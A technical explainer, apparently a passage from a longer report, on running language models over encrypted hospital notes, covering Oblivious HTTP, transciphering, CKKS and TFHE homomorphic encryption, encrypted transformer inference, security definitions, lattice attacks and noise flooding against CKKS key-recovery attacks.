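A protocol can also prevent any single party from knowing both who sent a request and what it contains. Thomson and Wood define one such protocol, Oblivious HTTP, in *RFC 9458*, a 2024 internet standard. The hospital encrypts its request with the server's public key and sends it to a relay run by a different organisation. The relay sees the hospital's network address but can't read the note. It forwards the request from its own address, so the server can decrypt the note without seeing the hospital's address. The server then returns an encrypted answer by the same route.

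If the two operators collude, they can match each ciphertext the relay forwarded with the one the server decrypted. This reveals which hospital sent which note, just as a direct connection to the server would have.

Even without collusion, the server reads the whole note, which may name the patient or the hospital. Login details would also identify the hospital. Thomson and Wood say the protocol is useful only for applications that don't carry information from one request to the next. A chat normally carries information over because the model needs the earlier messages to continue the conversation, and those messages let the server link the requests.

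An outsider who watches the traffic on both sides of the relay may also be able to match requests by their timing. Padding and a busier relay both help. The relay can also delay messages, though this slows the answer. A malicious relay could store the encrypted requests and read them later if it obtained the server's secret key. To limit this, the server can regularly switch to a new key and delete the old one.

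### Transciphering

Homomorphic encryption would hide the note from the server too, but it can increase the data a client has to send by many orders of magnitude, as Guimarães, Jacob and Pereira (2026) note in *PETCHA*. In TFHE, a scheme that can encrypt individual bits, one encrypted bit takes up to 2.5 kilobytes. A note of 2,000 characters has 16,000 bits, so it could grow from 2 kilobytes to 40 megabytes.

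Transciphering avoids this large upload by having the server convert an ordinary ciphertext into a homomorphic one. *Bidirectional Biometric Authentication Using Transciphering and (T)FHE* (2025) sets out the general method:

1. The hospital encrypts the note with a symmetric cipher such as AES and sends the ciphertext, which is about as long as the note. It also sends the symmetric key in homomorphically encrypted form.
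2. The server adds a homomorphic layer around the ciphertext, which requires only the hospital's public key.
3. The server runs the symmetric cipher's decryption procedure inside that layer, using the encrypted key. This removes the inner layer and leaves a homomorphic ciphertext of the note.

The server never sees the note or either secret key. At 2.5 kilobytes per bit, a 128-bit symmetric key takes 320 kilobytes, but the hospital can send it once and use it for many notes. A larger file of 3.4 MiB grows to about 87 GiB if the client encrypts it directly bit by bit, but only to about 3.8 MiB with transciphering. Transciphering saves less with schemes that pack many numbers into one ciphertext, because they expand the data less to begin with. The answer still comes back as a homomorphic ciphertext, although compression can reduce its size.

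In exchange, the server has to run a whole cipher under homomorphic encryption before it can start on the model. *A note about Authenticated Transciphering* (Drucker, 2023) reported converting 512 kilobytes of AES data to CKKS in 2.33 minutes on a commodity graphics processor (GPU), or 4.3 milliseconds per 16-byte block. *High-Throughput AES Transciphering using CKKS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 0.994 milliseconds per block for the same amount of data, or about 16 kilobytes per second. Its method converts a batch of 512 blocks (8 kilobytes), enough to hold the hospital's note, within three seconds on one GPU.

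Faster methods continue to appear. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Walsh LUT Evaluation on Lazy Bits for CKKS AES Transciphering*, measured a 3.25-fold speed-up on ordinary processors over a variant of an earlier method. Another approach replaces AES with a cipher designed to run efficiently under homomorphic encryption. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) lists HERA, designed mainly for CKKS, and Elisabeth, designed for TFHE. These ciphers are much newer than AES, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses. Transciphering also requires advance preparation and more complicated key management, according to *Efficient Mod Approximation and Its Applications to CKKS Ciphertexts* (2025), which proposes ways of packing data that use homomorphic encryption alone.

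Ordinary encryption is far faster. Microsoft states that the link encryption between its data centres runs at the full speed of the network hardware and adds no measurable delay. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link, that is 1.25 gigabytes per second, about 78,000 times the rate Bae and colleagues achieved. The comparison is rough because it sets dedicated network hardware against a GPU. But the slower rate covers only the conversion of the note, before the model processes any tokens.

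## How homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted data

After transciphering, the server has a homomorphic ciphertext of the note. It can run the model on this ciphertext without decrypting it, because arithmetic on ciphertexts performs corresponding arithmetic on the messages they encrypt. For example, if the server adds two ciphertexts in the prescribed way, the result decrypts to the sum of the two messages.

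### Four algorithms

Public-key encryption normally has three algorithms: key generation, encryption and decryption. A homomorphic scheme adds a fourth, evaluation. As Gentry defines it in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, evaluation takes the public key, a function f and some ciphertexts, and returns a ciphertext that decrypts to f of the original messages. The scheme is fully homomorphic if this works for every function a computer can calculate efficiently.

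Gentry also requires compactness, which means that a result must be no larger and no slower to decrypt than a fresh ciphertext, however complicated f is. Otherwise, the definition would allow a useless scheme in which the server returns the ciphertexts unchanged with a description of f, and the hospital decrypts them and does the calculation itself.

Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications. If x and y are bits, then xy is "x and y", 1 − x is "not x", and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) is "x or y". Combining these steps gives a circuit with a fixed shape, so the server has to process every part of the input. If it could skip a part, it would learn that this part didn't affect the result.

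The size of the output also has to be fixed in advance. A server running a language model on encrypted data can't see when the model has produced its end-of-text marker, so the hospital must either ask for a set number of tokens or tell the server when to stop. Asking for a set number prevents the answer's length from leaking information, but the server may compute tokens that nobody needs.

### From privacy homomorphisms to CKKS

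The idea of computing on encrypted data is almost as old as public-key encryption. In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) imagined a loan company that keeps encrypted records on a rented computer and wants to know its average loan size. The company could buy its own computer, or fetch the records and do the calculation at its office. It could persuade the computer's owner to modify the processor so that decrypted data existed only briefly inside it, which is roughly what hardware enclaves do today. Or it could use a "privacy homomorphism", the paper's term for encryption that would let the rented computer work on the records without decrypting them.

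One of their examples was the RSA cryptosystem, which encrypts a number x by raising it to a fixed power e modulo a large number. Multiplying the ciphertexts of x and y gives xᵉyᵉ, which equals (xy)ᵉ, the ciphertext of the product. RSA has no similar way to add encrypted numbers. In the discussion printed with the paper, Rabin pointed out that an attacker may already know some of the data, as a bank's depositor knows the size of a deposit. Rivest replied that all the systems he had presented were open to variations of that attack, and that he found none of them very satisfactory.

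Rivest and colleagues also proved that no such scheme can be secure if the server can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger. The server could then find any encrypted number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Modern schemes avoid this by keeping the result of a comparison encrypted, but then the server can't use the result to decide what to do next.

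Gentry published the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009 and showed that a scheme can evaluate any function if it can evaluate a slightly extended version of its own decryption procedure. In 2017, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published the CKKS scheme.

### A toy example

Most current schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors. Solving a set of linear equations is easy, but it becomes very hard when there are many unknowns and each equation is off by a small random amount.

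A toy version can work modulo 1024, so that 0 follows 1023. The secret key s is 37 and the messages are the whole numbers from 0 to 3. To encrypt a message m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, called noise, and computes:

b = a × s + 256 × m + e (modulo 1024)

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Multiplying m by 256 spaces the possible messages far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise.

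| Message | a | a × 37, modulo 1024 | Noise | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 665 | 3 | 665 + 256 + 3 = 924 |
| 2 | 250 | 34 | −2 | 34 + 512 − 2 = 544 |

To decrypt, the hospital computes b − a × 37 and rounds to the nearest multiple of 256. For the first ciphertext, 924 − 665 is 259, which rounds to 256, so the message is 1.

A server that doesn't know the secret can add the two pairs, which gives (351, 444) modulo 1024. To decrypt the sum, the hospital multiplies 351 by 37, which gives 699 modulo 1024, and subtracts 699 from 444. The result is −255, or 769 modulo 1024. Since 769 is 3 × 256 + 1, the message is 3 and the noise is 1. Adding the pairs adds their noise as well as their messages, and decryption works as long as the total noise stays between −128 and 128.

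Without the noise, anyone who knew that the first message was 1 could find the secret by solving 101 × s = 665. Even with the noise, an attacker could break the toy scheme by trying all 1,024 possible secrets. Real schemes replace a and s with long lists of numbers or with polynomials. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients to run Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta.

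Encrypting in the toy scheme requires the secret key. To let others encrypt, the hospital can publish many encryptions of zero as its public key. Anyone can then encrypt m by adding up a random selection of these and adding 256 × m to the second number of the sum.

### Why multiplication makes the noise grow

Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number multiplies both its message and its noise. Three times the first ciphertext is (303, 724), which decrypts to 777, or 3 × 256 + 9. The message went from 1 to 3 and the noise from 3 to 9.

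Multiplying two ciphertexts is more complicated. Decryption computes b − a × s, so the server needs a ciphertext that decrypts to the product of two such expressions:

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The server can calculate b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ without knowing s. But the result has three parts instead of two, and decrypting it requires s². Key switching turns it back into an ordinary pair, using an evaluation key from the hospital that contains s² in encrypted form.

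The product also has the wrong scale. The two example ciphertexts decrypt to 259 and 510 before rounding, and their product is 132,090, which is about 2 × 256². Dividing by 256, a step called rescaling, gives 516, or 2 × 256 + 4. The message is 2, as it should be, with noise of 4. Squaring this result and rescaling gives a message of 4 with noise of 16. Squaring once more gives 4,225, which is 16 × 256 + 129. The noise is now just over the limit of 128, so the hospital would read 17 instead of 16. (The example leaves out smaller errors that key switching and rounding add.)

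These products don't fit below 1024, so the modulus has to start much larger. Suppose it starts at 8,192 × 256³, or about 137 billion. Rescaling also divides the modulus by 256, so after three multiplications it is 8,192, which is too small for another. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it has left, which starts at 3 in this example.

Levels count multiplications in sequence. The server can compute x⁸ with three levels, by computing x², then x⁴, then x⁸, and multiplications it does in parallel share a level. A larger starting modulus gives more levels, but Park and colleagues explain that security limits the modulus for polynomials of a given size. Each operation is also slower at higher levels. In *Cachemir*, a system for generating text under encryption, the same multiplication of a vector by a matrix took 0.61 seconds at level 1 and 4.31 seconds at level 13 (Yu, Soto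 and colleagues, 2026).

### Bootstrapping

A language model needs far more multiplications in sequence than any practical modulus allows. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext that has become too noisy for further multiplication. Decryption is a computation, so the server can perform it on encrypted data. The hospital encrypts its secret key and sends it to the server. The server then uses the encrypted key to run the decryption procedure on the old ciphertext, which produces a new ciphertext of the same message. The new ciphertext's noise comes only from running this procedure, regardless of how much noise the old one had. Transciphering uses the same method, but the server runs the decryption procedure of an ordinary cipher such as AES.

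Gentry compares this to a jeweller, Alice, whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes so that they can't steal the gold. The gloves stiffen after one minute, before a worker can finish a complicated ring, so Alice supplies a second glovebox with the first box's key locked inside. The worker pushes the first box into the second through a one-way slot, uses the second box's gloves to unlock it, and continues assembling the ring.

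CKKS bootstrapping restores the modulus. In the toy example, the server could treat the ciphertext (351, 444) as one for a much larger modulus. Without the wrapping at 1024, 444 − 351 × 37 is −12,543, which is 769 − 13 × 1024. This is the right value, 769, plus a multiple of 1024 that the server has to remove without seeing it. A function that removes multiples of 1024 looks like a sawtooth, which polynomials approximate badly. CKKS instead uses a sine wave, which nearly matches the sawtooth close to each multiple. The approximation requires values much smaller than the original modulus, so it would not work for 769.

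Bootstrapping uses up levels too. In Cachemir it takes 15 and leaves 13 for the model. It also accounted for about three quarters of the time per token on an ordinary processor, so designers plan carefully where to put it. Yu, Soto and colleagues show that the server should normally wait until a ciphertext reaches level zero before refreshing it. The server can then restore only as many levels as the next steps need, which keeps those steps faster.

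### Which numbers each scheme handles

The main families of schemes differ in the kind of numbers they encrypt and in how many fit in a ciphertext.

| Scheme | Numbers | Values in one ciphertext | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV and BGV | Whole numbers, computed exactly | Many | Exact sums and products |
| TFHE | Bits or small whole numbers | One | Any function of a single value |
| CKKS | Approximate real numbers | Tens of thousands | The same arithmetic on many values |

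CKKS treats noise as part of the ordinary rounding error, whereas BFV and BGV have to remove it completely. CKKS suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors and apply the same operations to many numbers. Park and colleagues simulated CKKS errors in two Llama models and found that about 12 bits of precision left them no worse at predicting text.

TFHE can evaluate a function while it bootstraps by looking up the answer in a table. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a table that contains 6, 7, 3 and 5. If the encrypted input is 2, the server shifts the table by two places, so that 3 comes first, and extracts that entry without learning how far the table moved. A practical table has about 2,048 entries, which limits precision to roughly 11 bits.

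ROSETTA combines CKKS and TFHE to compute softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. ROSETTA uses CKKS for the exponentials because there are many of them in a narrow range, and TFHE for the division because it involves a single number that can vary widely. For 1,024 scores, the combination took 22.2 seconds, compared with 44.1 for CKKS alone and 57.9 for TFHE alone.

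A single 11-bit table was too coarse for the division and could more than double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. ROSETTA therefore splits the range into segments, each with its own table, and uses finer segments where the function changes fastest. This raises the precision to between 12 and 19 bits.

### One transformer block under CKKS

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention step, in which a token uses information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. A normalisation step before each of these keeps the numbers at a steady scale.

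*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, which uses CKKS to run all 32 blocks of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The client splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the row of numbers for each token and encrypts the rows. The server keeps the model's weights unencrypted and can see the prompt's length.

A CKKS ciphertext of the usual size has 32,768 slots, each holding one value. A token's row in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 values, so eight rows fit in one ciphertext. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot. It can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every value by the same number of slots. It picks out particular slots by multiplying the ciphertext by a list of zeros and ones, which uses up a level.

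These operations are enough to multiply an encrypted vector by a matrix of weights. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the encrypted vector is (5, 6). The server works along the diagonals of the matrix:

1. It multiplies the main diagonal, (1, 4), by (5, 6), which gives (5, 24).
2. It rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies this by the other diagonal, (2, 3), which gives (12, 15).
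3. It adds the two results to get (17, 39), the correct product.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 diagonals, and rotations are slow because each one needs key switching. Packing, the choice of which number goes in which slot, can greatly reduce the number of rotations. A single token's row fills only an eighth of a ciphertext, so Cachemir fills the remaining slots with copies of the row and multiplies eight diagonals at once. It also reuses rotations, which brings the total for such a matrix down to 52, compared with 375 for an earlier method that pads the empty slots with zeros.

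The weights also have to be converted into polynomials before the server can multiply by them. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier packing method to Llama-3-8B, preparing the weights took 63.5% of the time spent on matrix multiplication. The method needed a separate version of each weight for every position where it was used. Themis arranges the data so that several ciphertexts can share one version.

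In the attention step, the server multiplies each token's row by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the query against the keys of the earlier tokens, applies softmax to the scores, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. The queries, keys and values are all encrypted, so the scoring and averaging require multiplying ciphertexts together, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by known weights.

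### Replacing functions with polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can't directly compute softmax, the division by a square root in normalisation, or the activation function in the feed-forward step. In Llama, that activation function is SiLU, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The server has to replace all these operations with polynomials that approximate them over a chosen range.

Outside that range, a polynomial can be very inaccurate. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ reasonably well near zero. It gives 0.625 at x = −0.5, where the correct value is 0.607, but 5 at x = −4, where the correct value is 0.018.

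Themis uses a method from earlier work to keep the inputs to softmax small. The server first divides the scores by a power of two, so that a simple polynomial can approximate the exponentials. It then repeatedly squares the results and rescales them to add up to 1. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, if softmax gives 0.6 and 0.4 for two scores, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31, which is the softmax of scores twice as large.

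Ordinary software also subtracts the largest score first, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. Finding the largest of many encrypted scores takes a lot of computation, so Themis instead subtracts a fixed upper limit that its designers estimated from sample texts.

*Power-Softmax* (2024) instead changes the model, replacing softmax attention with a version based on powers that is easier to express as a polynomial. Models built this way performed about as well as ordinary transformers on several benchmarks. But a provider with a fine-tuned standard model would have to adapt or retrain it, whereas polynomial approximation works with the existing weights.

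### Taming the outliers

A wider range of inputs requires a polynomial of higher degree. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound in which, for a given error, the degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. A polynomial of degree d takes about log₂(d + 1) levels, so degree 15 takes four levels and degree 127 takes seven.

Language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest. An ordinary program can handle them easily, but CKKS must apply the same polynomial to every slot, so a single outlier increases the computation needed for all the values. Outliers also make bootstrapping less accurate, because it is designed for values between −1 and 1.

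Park and colleagues reduced the outliers in two ways, both borrowed from work on ordinary language models. First, some of the largest values appear when certain special tokens first occur in the input. The server can put these tokens in front of every prompt and process them in advance, without encryption, because they reveal nothing about the user. In Llama-2-7B, this reduced the largest input to normalisation from 2,244 to 7.65, and the largest input to SiLU from 23 to 10.8. The largest input to softmax fell less, from 39.2 to 32.8.

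Other outliers keep appearing at the same few positions in a token's row. The designers multiply the row by a matrix that spreads a large value over many positions without changing the row's length, for example turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). They adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, so the model's output stays the same and the server has no extra work. The largest output of one layer fell from 311 to 12.1 with the added tokens alone, to 14.9 with the spreading alone, and to 1.9 with both.

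Themis adopts these methods and measures the remaining range of inputs to each function in every block. It widens each range by a factor of 1.2 for safety. The ranges were much the same for Wikipedia articles and general web pages, although some positions differed. Neither collection resembles clinical notes, with their abbreviations and lists of test results. A hospital would want the provider to repeat the measurements on medical text, because an input outside the range could ruin the answer and the server couldn't detect the error.

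Fan and colleagues also found that the polynomials could be less precise than earlier work had assumed. They added random errors to an unencrypted copy of the model to see how much error each function could tolerate. SiLU tolerated errors about 80 times larger than the usual 12-bit limit, which let them reduce the average degree of its polynomial from 64 to 23. Lowering the degree matters most for SiLU because the server applies it to 14,336 numbers per token. The polynomials for normalisation still have an average degree above 200, but the server needs only one inverse square root per token for each normalisation step.

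With these polynomials, the model's perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79, but that test covered just eight short text samples and ran without encryption. Fan and colleagues report that the encrypted model predicted the expected next token in all three runs of one test, which is much weaker evidence that it would write the hospital a good answer.

### An encrypted key-value cache

Themis processes a prompt, but the hospital also needs an answer, which the model writes one token at a time. Ordinary systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each step processes only the newest token. Adding to the cache is awkward under encryption because the new numbers must go into the right slots of existing ciphertexts. Earlier packing methods were designed for a fixed number of tokens.

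Cachemir solves this by leaving gaps between the numbers of each key. Suppose a ciphertext has eight slots and each key has four numbers. The first token's key goes in slots 1, 3, 5 and 7. When the next token arrives, the server shifts its key by one place and adds it to the same ciphertext, where it fills slots 2, 4, 6 and 8. To compare a new query with both keys, the server writes each number of the query twice in a row, multiplies the query ciphertext by the key ciphertext, and adds up the products for each key. With Llama-3-8B, eight keys fit in one ciphertext, and the server starts a new ciphertext when one is full.

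The values need a different layout. Softmax produces a compact list with one number for each earlier token, and the server multiplies this list by the stored values. Cachemir therefore spreads each token's value over many ciphertexts, ordered so that the weighted average has the gaps that the next matrix multiplication requires. Adding a new token means updating all of these ciphertexts, but each update needs only a multiplication by zeros and ones, which takes little compute.

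For 1,024 tokens of Llama-3-8B, the encrypted cache takes about 17 gigabytes, or 17 megabytes per token. The weights, once converted into polynomials, take hundreds of gigabytes. Yu, Soto and colleagues estimate that a cache, without their other improvements, makes generating a token 28 to 39 times faster than in two earlier systems that lacked one. They calculated the earlier systems' times from operation counts, so the comparison is approximate.

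An encrypted cache also prevents the leak between customers that *Mirage* was designed to limit. When hospitals use different keys, the server can't compare or combine their ciphertexts, so it can't reuse one hospital's stored results for another. The provider loses the time that this reuse would have saved.

Park and colleagues save work by encrypting only part of the prompt. Their system accepts 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted. The hospital could send general instructions and medical guidelines unencrypted and put the confidential text at the end, although 128 tokens is too short for many notes. The server processes the public tokens at ordinary speed and caches their keys and values unencrypted. The public text still adds to the encrypted computation, because the server must compare every encrypted token with all of it, and the results of those comparisons are encrypted.

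### Functional encryption

Functional encryption also computes on encrypted data, but it reveals the result to whoever does the computing. The owner of a master key can issue a key for one function f. Someone who holds this key and a ciphertext of x learns f(x) and nothing else about x. With homomorphic encryption, the server can choose any function but can't read the result.

Functional encryption is useful when the server has to act on the result of its computation. A hospital could give its mail server a key that reveals only whether an incoming note is urgent, so that the server can alert a doctor without reading the note. Functional encryption would not suit the language model, because the provider could read the model's answer, which may repeat most of the note.

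The owner of the master key must also consider what the keys reveal together. A key that shows only whether a number is above 500,000 reveals one bit, but someone with keys for enough different thresholds could find the number by the halving attack that Rivest and colleagues described in 1978.

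## What the security proof of homomorphic encryption covers

When the hospital uses homomorphic encryption, the server holds the encrypted note, the evaluation keys and every intermediate result, but not the secret key. A proof shows that the server can learn nothing useful about the note's contents from what it holds, assuming a certain lattice problem is hard to solve. The proof covers only a server that follows the protocol and never sees a decrypted result.

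### The indistinguishability game

Cryptographers state the guarantee, called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), as a game. The attacker gets the public key and the evaluation keys, and chooses two messages of equal length. A referee flips a coin to decide which message to encrypt, and the attacker guesses which one it was. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) gives the standard definition, under which a scheme is secure if switching the encrypted message changes any efficient attacker's probability of answering "the second one" by only a negligible amount.

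Letting the attacker choose the messages makes the test strict. A server operator who knew everything in a note except whether an HIV test was positive still could not tell from the ciphertext. This addresses Rabin's 1978 concern about attackers who already know part of the data. The test also requires encryption to be random, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matched.

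The guarantee extends to everything the server computes, because the server uses only ciphertexts and public keys, and an attacker in the game could do the same computations. It also covers attempts to infer facts about the note, such as the diagnosis. A server that could identify the diagnosis from the ciphertext could win the game by choosing two notes with different diagnoses. For an observer with limited computing power, seeing the ciphertext therefore barely improves the chance of guessing such facts correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover the note's length, because the two messages in the game must have equal length.

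### From noisy equations to lattices

The toy scheme shows how lattices are involved. Suppose an attacker knows that the scheme's two ciphertexts, (101, 924) and (250, 544), contain the messages 1 and 2. Subtracting 256 and 512 from the second numbers leaves the pair (668, 32). Every possible key k gives a pair (101 × k, 250 × k) modulo 1024. These pairs, repeated every 1024 steps in both directions, form a regular grid called a lattice. The real key, 37, gives (665, 34), the closest grid point to (668, 32).

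Finding the key therefore means finding the nearest grid point. This is easy in two dimensions, but the known methods become extremely slow in the thousands of dimensions that real schemes use. Nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist, so the security proof is conditional. It shows that anyone who can win the game can also solve the learning-with-errors problem.

Bootstrapping needs another assumption because the hospital gives the server the secret key encrypted under that same key, and the hardness of learning with errors doesn't by itself show that this is safe. In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues list this assumption, "circular security", among those behind these schemes.

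Designers usually aim for a security level of 128 bits. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) defines the level by the ratio of the best attack's running time to its advantage, a measure of how well it succeeds. At 128 bits, this ratio is at least 2¹²⁸. A billion machines, each performing a billion steps per second, would need about 11 trillion years to perform 2¹²⁸ steps.

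To reach this level, designers estimate how much computation the best known attacks would need for a given polynomial size, modulus and amount of noise. A larger modulus makes the noise relatively smaller and the nearest grid point easier to find, so designers must also use larger polynomials, which slow down every operation. A 128-bit rating is an estimate, and it would fall if someone found a better attack.

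Security also depends on the form of the secret key. Keys made of small numbers, mostly zeros, make homomorphic encryption faster but give attackers a pattern to exploit. *SALSA*, a series of machine-learning attacks, trains a transformer to predict b from a, using many ciphertexts made with the same key, then extracts the key from the trained model. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) studied how the attacks' success depends on the amount of training data, using 400 million synthetic samples. *TAPAS* (2025) tested *SALSA* and a related attack on a single GPU and recovered sparse keys. These attacks target small, sparse keys, so they don't threaten learning with errors in general.

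### Lattice attacks in 2026

Practical schemes use lattices with extra structure. As Li and Micciancio note, every practical version of CKKS represents its keys and ciphertexts as polynomials, which makes computation much faster but gives the lattice a repeating pattern. Designers have usually estimated security as if this pattern did not help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes a statement to this effect from the security analysis of Kyber, the scheme behind the encryption standard ML-KEM.

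In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, gives the algorithm's running time as roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the degree of the polynomials. This assumes that the number of polynomials in each key stays fixed.

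This direction is worrying for homomorphic encryption because CKKS uses a single very large polynomial, whereas ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and becomes stronger by using more polynomials. Going from 256 to 65,536 coefficients raises n^(log₂ n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶, while 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

The formulas show how the number of operations grows, but the actual number is far higher. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. The attack also needs a large quantum computer. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now. However, CIRG expects improvements soon, and its estimates cover the standards, not polynomials of the size used in CKKS.

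Attacks that run on ordinary computers have also improved. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a certain class of logic problems always takes exponential time. Anthropic reported no new classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no new quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

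Other attacks from 2026 broke individual schemes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, that researchers found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovered the key of a small test version in under four hours on a 96-core server, but it doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. Each failure was in how the construction used its hardness assumption, not in the assumption itself.

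Earlier alarms had proved false. In 2024, two researchers independently found a fatal mistake in a claimed quantum attack on lattices eight days after its release, according to *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). The 2026 results give the hospital more reason for caution, because a server could store today's ciphertexts and decrypt them if an attack is found later, and a patient's note may stay sensitive for decades. CIRG encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. The hospital can do this in transit by sending the ciphertext over TLS, but the server must remove the TLS layer before computing on the ciphertext.

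### How a decrypted result reveals the key

CKKS meets the IND-CPA definition, but Li and Micciancio found a way to recover its secret key without breaking the lattice problem. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext (101, 924) decrypts to 259, the sum of 256 for the message and 3 for the noise. An exact scheme rounds this and returns 1, but CKKS leaves the noise in and would return 259/256, or 1.01171875.

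An observer who has both the ciphertext and this result can multiply the result by 256 to get 259 back. Decryption computes b − a × s, so 924 − 101 × s = 259, and therefore:

101 × s = 665 (modulo 1024)

The equation no longer contains any noise, so multiplying 665 by 365, the inverse of 101 modulo 1024, gives the key, 37. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but a single CKKS ciphertext usually provides enough equations to find all of them.

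Li and Micciancio tested this passive attack on the main open-source CKKS libraries, using computations common in machine learning, such as the variance of a dataset. In most settings it recovered the key every time, often within seconds. It failed in a few extreme cases, where converting the decrypted decimals back into a polynomial introduced too much rounding error. A more elaborate attack should work in theory even in those cases, but the researchers didn't run it.

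A hospital is safe from this attack as long as it keeps its decrypted results to itself. If it reported a fault by sending the model's decrypted token scores to the provider's support team, it could expose its key, because the server has the matching ciphertext. The risk is greater when a key is shared. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that encrypt their records under one public key so that investigators can request statistics. The answer to one approved query could give an investigator the key to every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes the same danger when several data owners train a model together and then receive it decrypted.

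Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPAᴰ, in which the attacker can also choose computations and see decrypted results, as long as the correct result would be the same for both candidate messages. Without this condition, the result itself would reveal which message the referee had encrypted.

### Flooding the noise

The usual fix is noise flooding, which adds fresh random noise to a result before releasing it. If the hospital adds −41 to 259, it releases 218 divided by 256. The observer then calculates 924 − 218 = 706, which differs from 101 × 37 by 41. This is another noisy equation, so the observer faces the original problem again.

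The size of the noise can reveal information about the encrypted messages even when its exact value is hidden, because multiplying ciphertexts produces more noise when the messages are larger. Li, Micciancio and colleagues used this to build an attack in which the encrypted numbers are either all zeros or a mix of large positive and negative values. The server adds products of these numbers that cancel out, so the correct answer is zero in both cases, but a noisier result suggests that the numbers were large.

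The added noise must make results with different hidden noise almost impossible to tell apart. Li, Micciancio and colleagues treat this problem like differential privacy, which makes neighbouring datasets hard to tell apart. For κ bits of security, they prove that about κ/2 extra bits of Gaussian noise are enough and that at least about κ/4 are necessary.

They reduce the noise required by setting the levels of computational and statistical security separately. They keep computational security at 128 bits because it can depend on future algorithms and hardware. Statistical security limits what an attacker can learn from the flooded results even with unlimited computing power, so a lower level may be acceptable. The table shows how much noise each choice requires, relative to the worst-case error in the result.

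| Statistical security | Extra noise for 1 release | Extra noise for 1,024 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 25.8 bits | 30.8 bits |
| 64 bits | 41.8 bits | 46.8 bits |
| 128 bits | 73.8 bits | 78.8 bits |

Each bit doubles the noise, so 46.8 bits means noise about 120 trillion times as large as the worst-case error. The result must still have enough accurate digits to be useful after this noise is added. If a library handles 64-bit numbers and the application needs 32 bits of precision, that leaves only about 32 bits for statistical security, which Li, Micciancio and colleagues consider too low for most uses. A language model needs less precision. Park and colleagues found 12 bits sufficient for Llama, which would leave the same library enough room for 64-bit statistical security and 1,024 releases, with about five bits left for CKKS's own errors.

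In *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Nürnberger (2024) proposes rounding off the digits that contain the noise instead of adding more noise. This makes CKKS behave more like an exact scheme.

### Attacks on weaker repairs and exact schemes

To add less noise, the CKKS library PALISADE measured the noise already in each ciphertext and matched the flooding to it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues showed that this is insecure, because the amount of flooding then depends on the noise it is supposed to hide.

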